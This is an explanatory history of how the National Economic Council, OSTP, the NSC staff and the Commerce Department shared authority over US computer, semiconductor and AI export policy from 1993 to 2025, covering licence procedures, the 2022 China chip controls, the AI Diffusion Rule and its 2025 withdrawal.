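# How the National Economic Council, OSTP, the NSC and Commerce have shared authority over US AI and chip policy

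## The four bodies and their powers, 1993 to 2016

Four US executive branch bodies share authority over artificial intelligence (AI) and semiconductor policy. The National Economic Council (NEC) coordinates economic policy from the White House. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on research and technology. The National Security Council (NSC) is the president's forum for security policy, supported by a White House staff under the national security adviser. The Department of Commerce writes and enforces export controls on goods with both civil and military uses. These rules forbid sending an item, software or technology abroad, or to certain users, without a government licence.

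Their responsibilities overlap because an advanced chip is an export that earns money for American companies, a tool that scientists need, and a part that a foreign military could use in weapons. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, described the same overlap in 1990s supercomputers, which helped engineers design cars and aircraft and let weapons designers test nuclear devices by simulation. Officials concerned mainly with lost sales tend to want looser limits than officials concerned mainly with weapons, so the choice of who leads partly determines the policy.

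### Legal basis, heads and functions

President Bill Clinton created the NEC by executive order on January 25, 1993, in his first week in office. Its director is the Assistant to the President for Economic Policy. The White House's *Establishment of the National Economic Council* (1993) gave the council four functions: to coordinate policy-making on domestic and international economic issues, coordinate economic advice to the president, ensure that decisions and programmes fit the president's stated goals, and monitor how the government carries out his economic agenda. Every department had to coordinate economic policy through the council, whether or not it had a seat. The Treasury secretary was still the senior economic official in the executive branch.

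Ten months later Clinton set up a second council in nearly the same words. The White House's *Establishment of the National Science and Technology Council* (1993) gives it five functions. As before, the council must coordinate policy-making, this time for science and technology, and keep decisions and programmes consistent with the president's goals. It must also help carry out the president's science agenda across the government, see that other federal policies take science into account, and further international cooperation. The order requires departments to coordinate science and technology policy through the council, as the earlier one did for economic policy.

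Chip policy is both economic and technological, and neither order ranks one council above the other. Clinton relied on shared membership instead. The national security adviser sits on both councils, the president's science assistant sits on the NEC, and the NEC's director sits on the science council. Bledsoe and Mayer concluded in *The National Economic Council* that the NEC controls an issue only when the president agrees, openly or tacitly, that it should.

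OSTP manages the National Science and Technology Council and has a firmer legal footing than the NEC, since Congress created it by statute in 1976. The council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists OSTP's duties as advising the president on policy and budgets that involve science, setting out the president's science programmes, and building partnerships with states, companies and universities. These duties do not include regulation. OSTP's director usually also serves as the president's science assistant.

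Congress also created the NSC, in the National Security Act of 1947. The president chairs it, and the national security adviser, formally the Assistant to the President for National Security Affairs, runs its staff.

Commerce is the only one of the four that can make a binding export rule. Its secretary acts through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), called the Bureau of Export Administration until 2002. The Export Administration Act expired in August 1994, and Clinton told Congress in the White House's *Revisions to the Export Control Regulations* (1995) that he was using emergency powers in its place. In 2001 Bush declared a new emergency for the same reason in *Executive Order No. 13222. Continuation of Export Control Regulations*. With no export statute in force for much of this period, the president had wide freedom to decide which departments would have a say.

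### The honest broker and the joint staff

Most former NEC directors describe the job as that of an "honest broker" who collects the departments' positions and presents them fairly to the president, whatever the broker's own opinion. Robert Rubin, the first director, told interviewers that he pressed his own views but kept them out of his management of the process. When he disagreed with Labor Secretary Robert Reich, he took Reich along to brief Clinton in person. The political scientist Chris Dolan, whom Bledsoe and Mayer cite, argues instead that Rubin and the next directors used the council to maximise their own power. Both accounts can be true, because the person who decides which options reach the president has influence even when every option is summarised fairly.

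The NEC and the NSC overlap by design on international questions. Clinton gave the NEC's director and the Treasury secretary seats on the NSC and merged staff from the two councils into a joint office for trade and international economics. George W. Bush enlarged the joint staff and put it under a deputy who reported to both the economic and the national security adviser. That deputy worked mostly with the NSC, where the international economic team had its offices. People based at the NSC could therefore have had a large part in a chip policy attributed to the NEC in those years.

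### Legal power, convening and the pen

AI and chip policy involves three kinds of authority, which often belong to different offices. Commerce has the legal power to issue export rules. The White House councils have the power to convene, which lets them call departments to a meeting, set the agenda and report the outcome to the president. The third kind, known in Washington as "holding the pen," belongs to the office that drafts a document and so decides which other offices' changes go in.

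Dean Ball, who drafted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan at OSTP in 2025, described the drafter's power in a Statecraft interview, *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. A draft goes through the interagency process, in which departments and White House offices settle a common position through meetings and written clearances. Some of their comments improve the text and others contradict each other, and when two agencies want opposite things, the drafter decides. Ball sent each agency only the passages that concerned it, which split one negotiation into 20 to 40 small ones running in parallel. The other White House offices got the whole plan about a month ahead. Agencies saw the full text only at the last minute, and even then he asked them to clear only their own parts.

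Ball also recalled receiving memos that gave him two hours to clear a recommendation but none of the background he needed to judge it.

Drafting policy documents matters most to offices with little other power. Ball said that OSTP has "no formal power", controls neither a budget nor an important choke point in the policy process, and has traditionally been a "little brother" to the larger NSC staff. One of the working principles of Tom Kalil, the second-ranking official at OSTP under President Barack Obama, was "Own the paper". One office can also draft a document that another signs, which was the central issue in a November 2026 dispute over a rule on remote access to chips. Commerce said the Treasury and the NSC had written the rule.

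### A disputed licence, step by step

The White House holds little of the legal power over a single export, as the formal procedure shows. *Administration of Export Controls* (Clinton, 1995), or Executive Order 12981, set out who decides when departments disagree about a licence. Suppose an American company applies in the spring of 1996 to sell powerful processors to a research institute abroad. Commerce favours the sale, but the Defense Department suspects that the institute works on missiles.

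Commerce registers the application, checks it and refers it to the departments of State, Defense and Energy and to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, all of which may review any application. Each must recommend approval or denial. An agency that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite the statute and regulation behind them. An agency that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection. In this case, Defense recommends denial before the deadline.

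Because of the disagreement, the case goes to the Operating Committee, where officials from all five bodies present their positions. At this level the chair, whom the Commerce secretary appoints, decides alone, without a vote, and in this case approves the sale.

Defense can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, a panel of assistant secretaries with a chair from Commerce. A Senate-confirmed official must make the appeal in writing. Each of the five bodies has one vote and the majority decides, so Defense needs two other votes. If Defense loses, its secretary can appeal by letter to the Commerce secretary. The case then goes to the Export Administration Review Board, where the heads of the same five bodies also decide by majority vote. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Central Intelligence Agency take part at every level without a vote. A department head who loses at the board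 can make a final appeal by letter to the president.

| Stage | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce checks and refers the application | 9 | 9 |
| Departments review it and recommend | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee chair decides | 14 | 53 |
| Losing department may appeal | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee votes | 11 | 69 |
| Losing department may appeal | 5 | 74 |
| Review Board votes | 11 | 85 |
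| Losing department may appeal to the president | 5 | 90 |

The stages add up to the 90 days that Clinton allowed for resolving an application or referring it to the president. Time spent on some tasks, such as checking a foreign buyer or obtaining assurances from its government, does not count toward the limit, and the president has no deadline. As of March 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* still has the same levels and time limits. It also still includes a seat for the arms control agency, although the State Department absorbed that agency in 1999.

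The NEC, OSTP and the NSC staff have no vote at any level, and their other means of changing policy are weak. The committees may invite other agencies to take part, and the head of any agency with an interest can ask the Commerce secretary to put a case before the board. White House staff can also advise the president on the rare case that reaches him.

Executive Order 12981, however, governs licence applications, not how the government writes the rules that determine which chips need a licence. Changing those rules can remove a whole class of sales from review. The number of computer export licences fell when the Clinton administration loosened its computer controls in 1996, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO. The White House offices have had their influence in the writing of these rules, where a president wants one policy from several departments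 and someone has to run the meetings and draft the text.

### Computer controls under Clinton

The Clinton administration revised its controls on powerful computers six times, and different bodies led at different points. Commerce led first. In *Remarks Announcing the National Export Strategy and an Exchange With Reporters*, Clinton (1993) credited Commerce Secretary Ron Brown, who had chaired the interagency committee on trade promotion. He also thanked national security officials for supporting the changes, calling their support "a marked change from times past". The administration raised the legal definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second, regulators' measure of computing speed at the time). Johnston called the reforms a victory for free traders over the advocates of nonproliferation, whose warnings the administration had largely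 ignored.

The administration loosened the controls a second time in 1995. Clinton (1995), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, argued that the old rules had required licences for machines that anyone could buy in shops in Asia and Europe. In 1997, news reports revealed that American computers had turned up in Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and in Chinese research centres with possible military links. Congress tightened the controls that November. GAO reported a year later that the administration had based the 1995 decision on a Stanford University study that lacked evidence for its main conclusion, that nobody could control such computers any longer. The study also did not examine what countries of concern could do with them.

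By July 1999 the White House was running the process, and the security side had a larger part in it. Chief of Staff John Podesta announced that year's revision with the Commerce secretary and the deputy defense secretary. In *Press Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta, Commerce Secretary William Daley* (1999), Podesta first said that Defense, Commerce, State and Energy had reviewed the controls under an "NSC process". He later called it an "NSC/NEC process" that ended in a joint recommendation to the president. The NEC thus shared in chip policy by co-convening the review, while Commerce kept the legal power to issue the rule.

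Commerce and Defense gave different reasons for the decision. Commerce Secretary William Daley held up a PlayStation that the old limits would have covered and warned that companies without foreign sales could not pay for their next generation of products. Podesta put the likely loss at nearly $4 billion over four years. Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre said speed alone was a poor guide to danger, because American engineers had designed the stealth fighter on the equivalent of a 100-MTOPS machine. He added that inspectors could not track a product that sold in the hundreds of thousands each month. The decision raised the limit for single chips from 1,200 to 1,900 MTOPS. For countries that posed a proliferation risk, it raised the threshold from 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS for civilian buyers and from 2,000 to 6,500 for military buyers.

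In return, Defense secured a review of the limits by officials every six months, blocking industry's proposal that they rise automatically with the market. It also kept the separate, lower threshold for military buyers. GAO testified in 2000 that it could not assess the new levels because the case for them rested on two terms, "widely available" and "uncontrollable", that no law or regulation defined. The administration loosened the controls again in January 2001, and officials from the same three offices presented the change in the White House's *Telephone Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta* (2001).

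### AI and semiconductor reports under Obama

In its early years, Obama's NEC had posts dedicated to cybersecurity, innovation and manufacturing, but Bledsoe and Mayer found that the cybersecurity post no longer existed by 2016. That year the White House first took up AI as a subject of its own, with OSTP leading the work.

It did so through the National Science and Technology Council, which chartered a subcommittee on machine learning and AI in May 2016. Ed Felten of OSTP co-chaired it with Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a laboratory agency within Commerce. Seven White House offices had seats, including the NEC and the NSC. The subcommittee produced the National Science and Technology Council's October report on AI, which covers regulation, research, fairness and weapons. A task force of the same council produced a companion plan for federal AI research,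 according to the Computing Research Association (2017).

In December a different group examined jobs and wages. Staff from the Council of Economic Advisers, the Domestic Policy Council, the NEC, the budget office and OSTP jointly wrote the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016). The heads of those three councils signed it, as did OSTP's director, John Holdren, and the US chief technology officer, Megan Smith. No single office led the work, and the NSC is not listed as a contributor.

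The president's outside science advisers handled chip policy. In October, the White House's *President's Council Launches Semiconductor Working Group* (2016) announced a group chaired by Holdren and Paul Otellini, a former chief executive of Intel. The other ten members were mostly current or former technology executives, and they included Laura Tyson, who had been Clinton's NEC director. Two NEC officials and three from OSTP supported the group. PCAST's *Ensuring Long-Term U.S. Leadership in Semiconductors* (2017) lists no staff from the NSC or Commerce, although Commerce welcomed the result and described its own year of talks with chip companies.

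The advisers were responding to China, particularly its plan to put about $150 billion of public and state-influenced money into semiconductors over ten years. They mainly recommended that the United States innovate faster, because export controls could slow the spread of technology but not stop it. They advised the government to keep using those controls for national security but not for economic goals, since a wider use "could easily backfire". However, if Beijing used subsidised production to undermine American companies on which the military depended, they wrote, officials should take that into account when judging whether a particular export or takeover threatened national security.

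## National security staff take the lead on chip controls, 2017 to January 2025

Donald Trump took office shortly after Obama's science advisers had warned against using export controls for economic goals. His administration soon used those controls against Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, during a trade dispute with Beijing. His economic and security officials approached the company differently.

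### Huawei, 2019 and 2020

In 2019 Commerce put Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that cannot receive American technology without a licence. The listing did little at first, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which drew on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. Suppliers argued that goods shipped from factories outside the United States were not American exports. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, said officials inflicted far less pain than they had promised.

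The economic officials soon looked for a way to restart sales. In July 2019, NEC director Larry Kudlow and Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin invited chip and software companies to the White House. TechCentral's *Tech giants, US government meet over Huawei ban* (2019) cites people familiar with the plan as saying the meeting was to discuss selling to Huawei again. A White House official told Reuters (2019), more vaguely, that it was a discussion of economic matters.

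Trump joined Kudlow and Mnuchin at the meeting. The guests included the chief executives of Google, Cisco, Intel, Qualcomm and Broadcom (Fox Business, *Google, Intel, Micron CEOs meet with Trump on Huawei and US economy*). The executives asked Commerce to decide promptly on licences, and Trump agreed (Associated Press, *Trump meets with chipmakers on Huawei, other economic issues*, 2019). Kudlow said afterwards that they had otherwise discussed how to build 5G networks better and faster (Inside Towers, *Tech Firms Advocate for Huawei Sales in Trump Meeting*, 2019).

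Kudlow had used the NEC's power to call meetings, but neither he nor Mnuchin could issue a licence. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross could, and he had recently said that his department would approve sales to Huawei only where they posed no threat to national security. The companies therefore left with a promise of quick licensing decisions, but Commerce would still apply Ross's test.

In 2020 the administration closed the gap that suppliers had used. It invoked the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to goods made anywhere with American technology. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, used such technology, so Commerce could stop it from selling to Huawei even though its chips never entered the United States. Commerce also put SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, on the Entity List. The administration pressed the Dutch government to restrict sales of the most advanced chipmaking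 machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under President Joe Biden, credited the halt in ASML's sales to Matt Pottinger, Trump's deputy national security adviser, and the people around him. Estevez saw "a continuity of action" between those measures and Biden's (*Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, The Wire China).

OSTP led on AI research, a separate issue that drew less attention. Trump started a national AI initiative by executive order in February 2019 and had OSTP's National Science and Technology Council coordinate it. Congress then included the initiative in a defence bill. Trump vetoed the bill over an unrelated dispute about internet companies, but Congress overrode the veto and the initiative became law.

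That law required a National AI Initiative Office, which OSTP's director set up in January 2021, days before the administration ended. ITPro's *White House launches AI Initiative Office* describes it as a central point of contact for federal AI work, including research, training and foreign research partnerships. The administration had requested a modest sum for AI research outside defence in its 2020 budget, just under $1 billion. The White House's main AI office was not responsible for export controls, so it had no formal part in deciding which countries could buy AI chips.

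### The rule of October 7, 2022

Several of Biden's technology advisers joined the administration with a plan for chip controls. Jason Matheny had led the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, where Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Saif Khan had co-written reports calling for tighter limits on China's access to chips and chipmaking tools. Chris McGuire had led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to study AI and defence. By 2021 all five worked on the NSC staff or at OSTP.

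Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia interviewed 33 former Biden officials for a Carnegie Endowment (2026) history of the administration's China policy. In their account, the NSC staff's Technology Directorate, with Chhabra as senior director, led the push for controls. He and McGuire worked with the NSC's international economics team to find the points in the supply chain where China depended most on American technology, and the legal tools for cutting off its access. The cabinet-level committee of the NSC approved their strategy paper in the summer of 2021, and a first version of the controls was ready late that year. The White House had therefore settled on an approach before Estevez took over BIS, the agency that would issue the rule, in April 2022.

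The departments agreed that some controls were necessary but argued for most of a year about how far to go. The NSC staff, the Pentagon, State and Energy wanted broad limits. Commerce, the US Trade Representative and above all the Treasury wanted narrower ones. Chivvis and Hsia do not place the NEC in either group.

Treasury officials expected China to catch up whatever the United States did. They preferred to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, which would give Washington leverage in later negotiations, and they feared that a ban would push Beijing to build its own industry sooner. The NSC staff answered that Beijing was already replacing American suppliers, so the dependence would not last, and that in the meantime the chips would help the Chinese military. They also assumed that AI capabilities grow exponentially with computing power, so a small early restriction would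 have a large effect later.

Biden sided with the NSC staff but told them to keep the controls narrow, using phrases like "use a scalpel". The dispute and industry lobbying delayed the rule and made the administration more cautious in introducing it. The final push came in August 2022, when House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan and China responded with large military exercises. One official told the Carnegie Endowment that this "enabled us to pull the trigger".

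BIS issued the controls on October 7 as an interim final rule, a regulation that takes effect before the government has considered public comments. They had four main parts:

- Exporters needed a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips, and officials would normally refuse it.
- Foreign chipmakers that used American technology faced the same limit, through the foreign direct product rule.
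- American companies could not sell Chinese firms the equipment or components to make advanced chips.
- Americans could not provide software updates and other services to China's most advanced chip factories, as the NZ Herald explained.

CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* called the package the most expansive export control action in decades. Its limits applied to a whole country, whereas Trump had mostly restricted named companies such as Huawei.

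The aim of the controls had also changed. Clinton's officials had kept raising the computer limits as faster machines became common. National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan rejected that practice in September 2022. He said the United States had tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but that it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, as quoted in JD Supra's *Export Controls on Chips to China*. The technical argument was that a buyer can link many older chips to match the computing power of fewer new ones. A lead of two generations therefore gives little protection against a rival that can buy enough older chips and is willing to pay for the extra electricity.

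BIS's first rule set limits on a chip's processing speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, then designed two models for China, the A800 and H800, that stayed within the limits. "We didn't get the parameter exactly right," Estevez said in January 2025 at the CSIS event *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology*. Almost nobody on his team had ever made a semiconductor. He later got help from the engineers Commerce had hired to run its chip subsidies.

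In October 2023 BIS changed the measure to total processing performance, which covered both chips, but Chinese companies had already bought H800s. Allen noted at the same event that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had used H800s to train an AI model that rivalled American ones on some measures.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The 2022 and 2023 rules did not stop Chinese companies from buying smuggled chips or renting time on chips in data centres in third countries. On January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, another interim final rule, which extended chip controls to most of the world. A former official described the idea to the Carnegie Endowment as "a nonproliferation regime for supercomputers".

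The rule sorted countries into three groups. The table gives the limits in graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which companies train most AI models. The limits come from Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes* and the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
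|---|---|---|
| Close partners | 18, including Germany, Japan, Taiwan and the UK | No cap, and generally no licence if the buyer certifies compliance |
| Most other countries | About 150 | Licence and a cap of about 50,000 GPUs per country, or 100,000 if the government signs a security agreement |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | Includes China and Russia | Strict licensing continues |

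Buyers outside the last group could each order up to about 1,700 GPUs a year without a licence, and these orders did not count against their country's cap. Large buyers could also avoid the national cap by meeting security standards and becoming a "verified end user". A company from the middle group with that status could buy up to 320,000 GPUs over two years.

American cloud companies with the status could build abroad without a licence for each site, provided they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. They could put no more than a quarter outside the group of close partners, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. A company with a million GPUs could therefore place at most 70,000 in India, for example.

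The rule also restricted model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run it. It covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Officials would normally refuse to allow the export of these weights to any country except the 18 partner countries.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the rule as turning chip sales into a diplomatic tool, because governments had to offer something to get more chips. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* objected that it would create artificial scarcity in the middle group and leave a few American companies to allocate the supply. Five technology trade groups had made a similar case to the White House in December, in SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024). They expected the caps to drive countries towards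 Chinese suppliers and doubted that BIS had enough staff to enforce a worldwide system. They also objected to the administration classing the rule as "not economically significant", which allowed it to skip a fuller public process.

Sullivan replied that agencies had met repeatedly over eight months and considered companies' views each time. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said her department had "taken pains" to consult industry and Congress, and invited the next administration to make changes after the 120-day comment period. Buchanan, by then out of government, defended the policy at a symposium reported in The National (2025). He argued that if computing power matters so much and the United States and its allies dominate it, they should be careful where they send it. In May 2025 BIS said it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim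 Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

### How much the White House wrote

Dean Ball, who worked at OSTP in 2025, said in his Statecraft interview that White House staff had "very heavily influenced" the Biden chip controls. He had not served under Biden and was repeating what he had heard and what others had said in public. He was also contrasting the Biden White House with Trump's, which in his view left such rules to Commerce, so he had a reason to stress the difference.

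People who did serve under Biden largely support his account. A former Commerce official told The Wire China that Chhabra had come in with "a clear sense of purpose" and stretched existing law as far as it would go. The White House also took part in technical decisions. Estevez recalled Sunday afternoon phone calls with Raimondo and Sullivan about a single parameter of a rule, and wondering whether Sullivan should be doing something else.

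Commerce did not always win these arguments. The Wire China, relying on a single source, reported that Commerce proposed in 2023 to let Nvidia sell China a chip roughly equal to the A800, and that three other agencies and the White House refused. Estevez said in 2026 that he "wasn't a big fan" of some factors in the Diffusion Rule, which his own bureau had issued, though he thought its method was good. The trade groups addressed their letter to White House Chief of Staff Jeff Zients and to Sullivan, apparently because they thought those two were in charge. They sent Raimondo a copy but did not write to the NEC's director.

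Some of this evidence comes from people describing their own importance. Chivvis and Hsia thank Chhabra, McGuire and Sullivan for their help, and warn readers about possible "self-aggrandizements" in the interviews. Commerce also had influence. It and the Treasury slowed the 2022 rule, and Raimondo later led much of the effort to press Japan and the Netherlands to match American controls. Estevez consulted chipmakers and AI companies to work out the 2023 threshold.

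Ball's word "influenced" is well supported, but "wrote" would go too far because none of these officials said who drafted the legal text. The NSC staff set the aim and scope of the controls and sometimes argued over individual numbers. BIS issued the rules, which by Estevez's count had grown from about 30 pages to 250.

### Subsidies, AI policy and a council that Biden did not create

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had criticised this arrangement before most of it took shape. In its March 2021 final report, it argued that leadership in technology had become a source of both economic and military strength, and that no part of the White House was set up to deal with both. The NSC treated technology mainly as a security matter and the NEC treated it mainly as an economic one, while OSTP had the expertise but too little influence to settle disputes between them. The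 commission proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council, chaired by the vice president and run by a new assistant to the president, to write a national technology strategy and make sure departments carried it out.

There are reasonable objections to such a body. Like the NEC, it would have depended on the president's backing, and since the NSC and the NEC would still have existed, it could easily have become one more participant in the same disputes. Speaking about White House staffing in general, Ball told Statecraft that larger staffs make turf wars more likely. His interviewer cited Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, who objects to White House "czars" whose work overlaps with that of cabinet departments. However, the split between the Treasury and the NSC staff over the 2022 rule was the kind of dispute the commission had in mind. Biden had to settle it himself, and it took most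 of a year.

Biden never created the council. At first he relied on people with more than one post, such as Matheny, who worked for both the NSC and OSTP and covered technology policy at home and abroad. Later Biden set up separate groups for different problems.

One of them dealt with chip subsidies. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $52.7 billion for semiconductors, most of it for Commerce to spend on factories and research in the United States. Raimondo had led the administration's campaign for the bill. Later that August, Biden created a steering council by executive order, with the NEC's director, the national security adviser and OSTP's director as joint chairs. Commerce still ran the programme and awarded the money. The council combined the same three perspectives as the commission's design, but it covered only one law. It gave the NEC an equal place in domestic chip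 policy six weeks before BIS issued export controls in which the NEC had no visible role.

Biden's executive order of October 2023 set safety, privacy and labour policies for AI across the government. It also created a White House AI Council, led by the deputy chief of staff for policy, Bruce Reed, rather than by the NEC, the NSC staff, OSTP or Commerce, though all four had seats. Buchanan, previously the NSC staff's director for technology, was by then the White House's special adviser on AI, according to his introduction at CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024).

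The NEC had a large part in the order. NEC official Elizabeth Kelly helped write its domestic sections, including those on competition, privacy and workers. In February 2024 Raimondo made her the first director of the AI Safety Institute, a new Commerce office for testing advanced models, where she carried out part of the order.

In September 2024 the administration turned to the electricity and building permits that AI data centres need. After a meeting with executives from Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, the White House announced a task force led jointly by the NEC, the NSC and Reed's office. Its job was to coordinate federal policy on data centres, give each agency a single point of contact for developers, and identify where the government needed new legal powers. The published list of attendees at the meeting includes four NEC officials and three from the NSC side, but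 nobody from OSTP.

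## A smaller NSC and more power for Commerce, January 2025 to March 2026

Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025, and revoked Biden's AI order the same day. Three days later he signed his own order, which required an AI action plan within 180 days and specified who would write it.

### The January 2025 order and the AI Action Plan

The order, as reproduced by the trade-law website CustomsMobile, assigned the plan to Michael Kratsios, the president's science assistant and soon also OSTP's director; David Sacks, a venture capitalist who held the new post of special adviser for AI and crypto; and Mike Waltz, the national security adviser. They had to work "in coordination with" the NEC's director, the domestic policy adviser, the budget director and the heads of relevant agencies. The NEC's director could therefore comment on the plan but had no part in submitting it. Kratsios and Waltz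 decided which agencies were relevant, with no formal say for Sacks. The order does not name Commerce in this passage.

The same three officials had to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever conflicted with the new policy. Where an agency could not undo a measure immediately, Kratsios and the agency's head were to grant all available exemptions in the meantime. The budget director also had to work with Kratsios to revise two Biden memoranda. These additional tasks gave Kratsios more formal duties than Sacks or Waltz.

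Ball told Statecraft that, in practice, OSTP had the lead within days. The office asked the public for ideas and received more than 10,000 responses, including some from dairy farmers' groups. Kratsios said at CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025) that he had wondered whether anyone would answer a request from an office few people had heard of.

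By late April Ball had a draft that was about three-quarters the same as the final version. He spent the next two and a half months revising it with the agencies, partly to settle the wording and partly to win over the leaders who would have to carry it out. He also used AI to predict their objections. Commerce saw nearly the whole plan during this period because so many recommendations mentioned the department.

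The plan came out in July 2025 with more than 90 recommendations on innovation, infrastructure and exports. Ball limited them to steps that agencies could take with their existing powers and budgets, and called the result a "should" document because agencies did not have to follow it. John Hamre, who ran CSIS and had defended the 1999 computer limits as deputy defense secretary, gave OSTP much of the credit. He said no single department could design policy for a technology that affected all of them, so the work had to happen in the president's office.

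The plan called for stricter enforcement of export controls, closer work between BIS and the intelligence agencies, and a study of ways to verify where chips are. It did not settle the main question of which chips China could buy. Ball thought a worldwide licensing rule made sense if it dropped the Diffusion Rule's country groups, but he said it was not in the plan "because BIS writes its own rules".

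Two executive orders that Trump signed with the plan gave Commerce more work. Under one, the department must arrange financial support for large data centre projects, in consultation with OSTP. The other created the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies propose packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications for particular countries. Commerce chooses the packages after consulting State, Defense, Energy and OSTP, and State coordinates government loans and guarantees for them. Neither order gives the NEC's director or the national security adviser a role, although their offices had jointly led Biden's data centre task force a year earlier.

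### The NSC cuts

The White House had meanwhile cut the NSC staff in several rounds. On January 22, 2025, it told 160 officials on loan from departments to clear their desks, according to *The Purge* (Curlee, 2026). Julia Curlee was the NSC's acting senior director for intelligence programmes until the White House dismissed her on April 2.

Fortune (2025) reported that David Feith, the senior director for technology and national security, was also dismissed that week. Feith had the technology portfolio that Chhabra had held under Biden. Laura Loomer, a far-right activist, had given Trump a list of staff she considered disloyal. According to two sources in KSL's *White House national security officials fired, sources say, in Trump's first purge*, some of the dismissals came before she met Trump, so her list cannot explain all of them.

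Waltz and his deputy lost their posts on May 1, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio also became acting national security adviser. Later that month Trump and Rubio decided to halve the NSC's staff of about 350 and move many of the council's powers to State and Defense, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). A source told NPR (2025) that the cut would leave the NSC about as large as it was at the end of Trump's first term.

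Curlee counts only policy staff and describes a much deeper cut:

| Period | NSC policy staff |
|---|---|
| Clinton | About 100 |
| George W. Bush, after September 2001 | About 204 |
| Obama, at the peak | 222 |
| Trump, end of first term | About 119 |
| Biden, end of term | 186 |
| Trump, June 2025 | Fewer than 50 |

The total of 350 probably includes support staff, which would explain part of the difference. But if Curlee's figures are right, the NSC had less than half as many policy staff in June 2025 as at the end of Trump's first term. The White House later reversed some of the cuts. Sullivan, Lai and Drozdiak (2025), in *Trump Administration Restaffs National Security Council After Cutting Its Size*, reported that the NSC was hiring again under Rubio's direction as it dealt with China, Gaza and Ukraine.

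### OSTP inherits the AI work

Ball said the May reorganisation particularly affected technology policy. Work that the NSC staff had shared with OSTP passed to OSTP by default, and "anything vaguely AI-related" went to him. This included unfinished executive orders, which he had to circulate to the agencies that would carry them out. By the figures he had heard, OSTP had 25 or 30 people when he left that summer, compared with about 150 under Biden.

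Ball thought the change gave OSTP more power and status inside the White House but possibly less influence over the departments. A Cabinet secretary finds it hard to resist all the president's senior assistants when they agree, and usually has to compromise. Once the NSC staff stopped taking part, OSTP lost the most powerful member of that coalition. Ball said the White House still worked with Commerce on chip rules but generally took the view that "that's Commerce's rule and we're going to let Commerce do it."

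Ball took part in the new arrangement and admired it. He called it "a new philosophy of statecraft" and was angry that journalists had paid it so little attention, though he accepted that it was too early to judge the results. His remark about OSTP's weakness with departments is more persuasive because it does not flatter his old office. His description of Commerce's independence fits rule-writing better than the decisions about Nvidia's sales to China, which Trump increasingly made himself.

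### Withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule

The first large chip decision concerned the AI Diffusion Rule, Biden's worldwide licensing system. Cloud companies and AI developers wanted it repealed. In April 2025, seven Republican senators urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw it, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

Commerce did so on May 13, two days before companies had to start complying. Jeffrey Kessler, the new head of BIS, told his officers not to enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) justified the decision mainly on the grounds that the rule would have burdened American companies and had offended dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. On the same day the bureau warned companies about using Huawei's AI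 chips, letting Chinese developers train models on American chips, and selling chips to buyers who might divert them.

Sacks argued for the withdrawal in public, telling an investment forum in Riyadh that the rule had restricted the spread of American technology and that diversion was no risk "with a friend like Saudi Arabia", WBOW reported. The Council on Foreign Relations concluded that the administration had dropped the rule partly to sell advanced chips to the Gulf states. Sacks also defended a planned data centre campus in the United Arab Emirates. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, he said that American cloud companies would own and operate most of the campus's computing power and that the Emirates would fund data centres at least as large in the United States.

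The NEC and the NSC staff had no visible part in the withdrawal. The NSC staff had done much to shape Biden's chip controls, but by May 13 the White House had fired the NSC's technology director, and Rubio was running both the NSC staff and the State Department.

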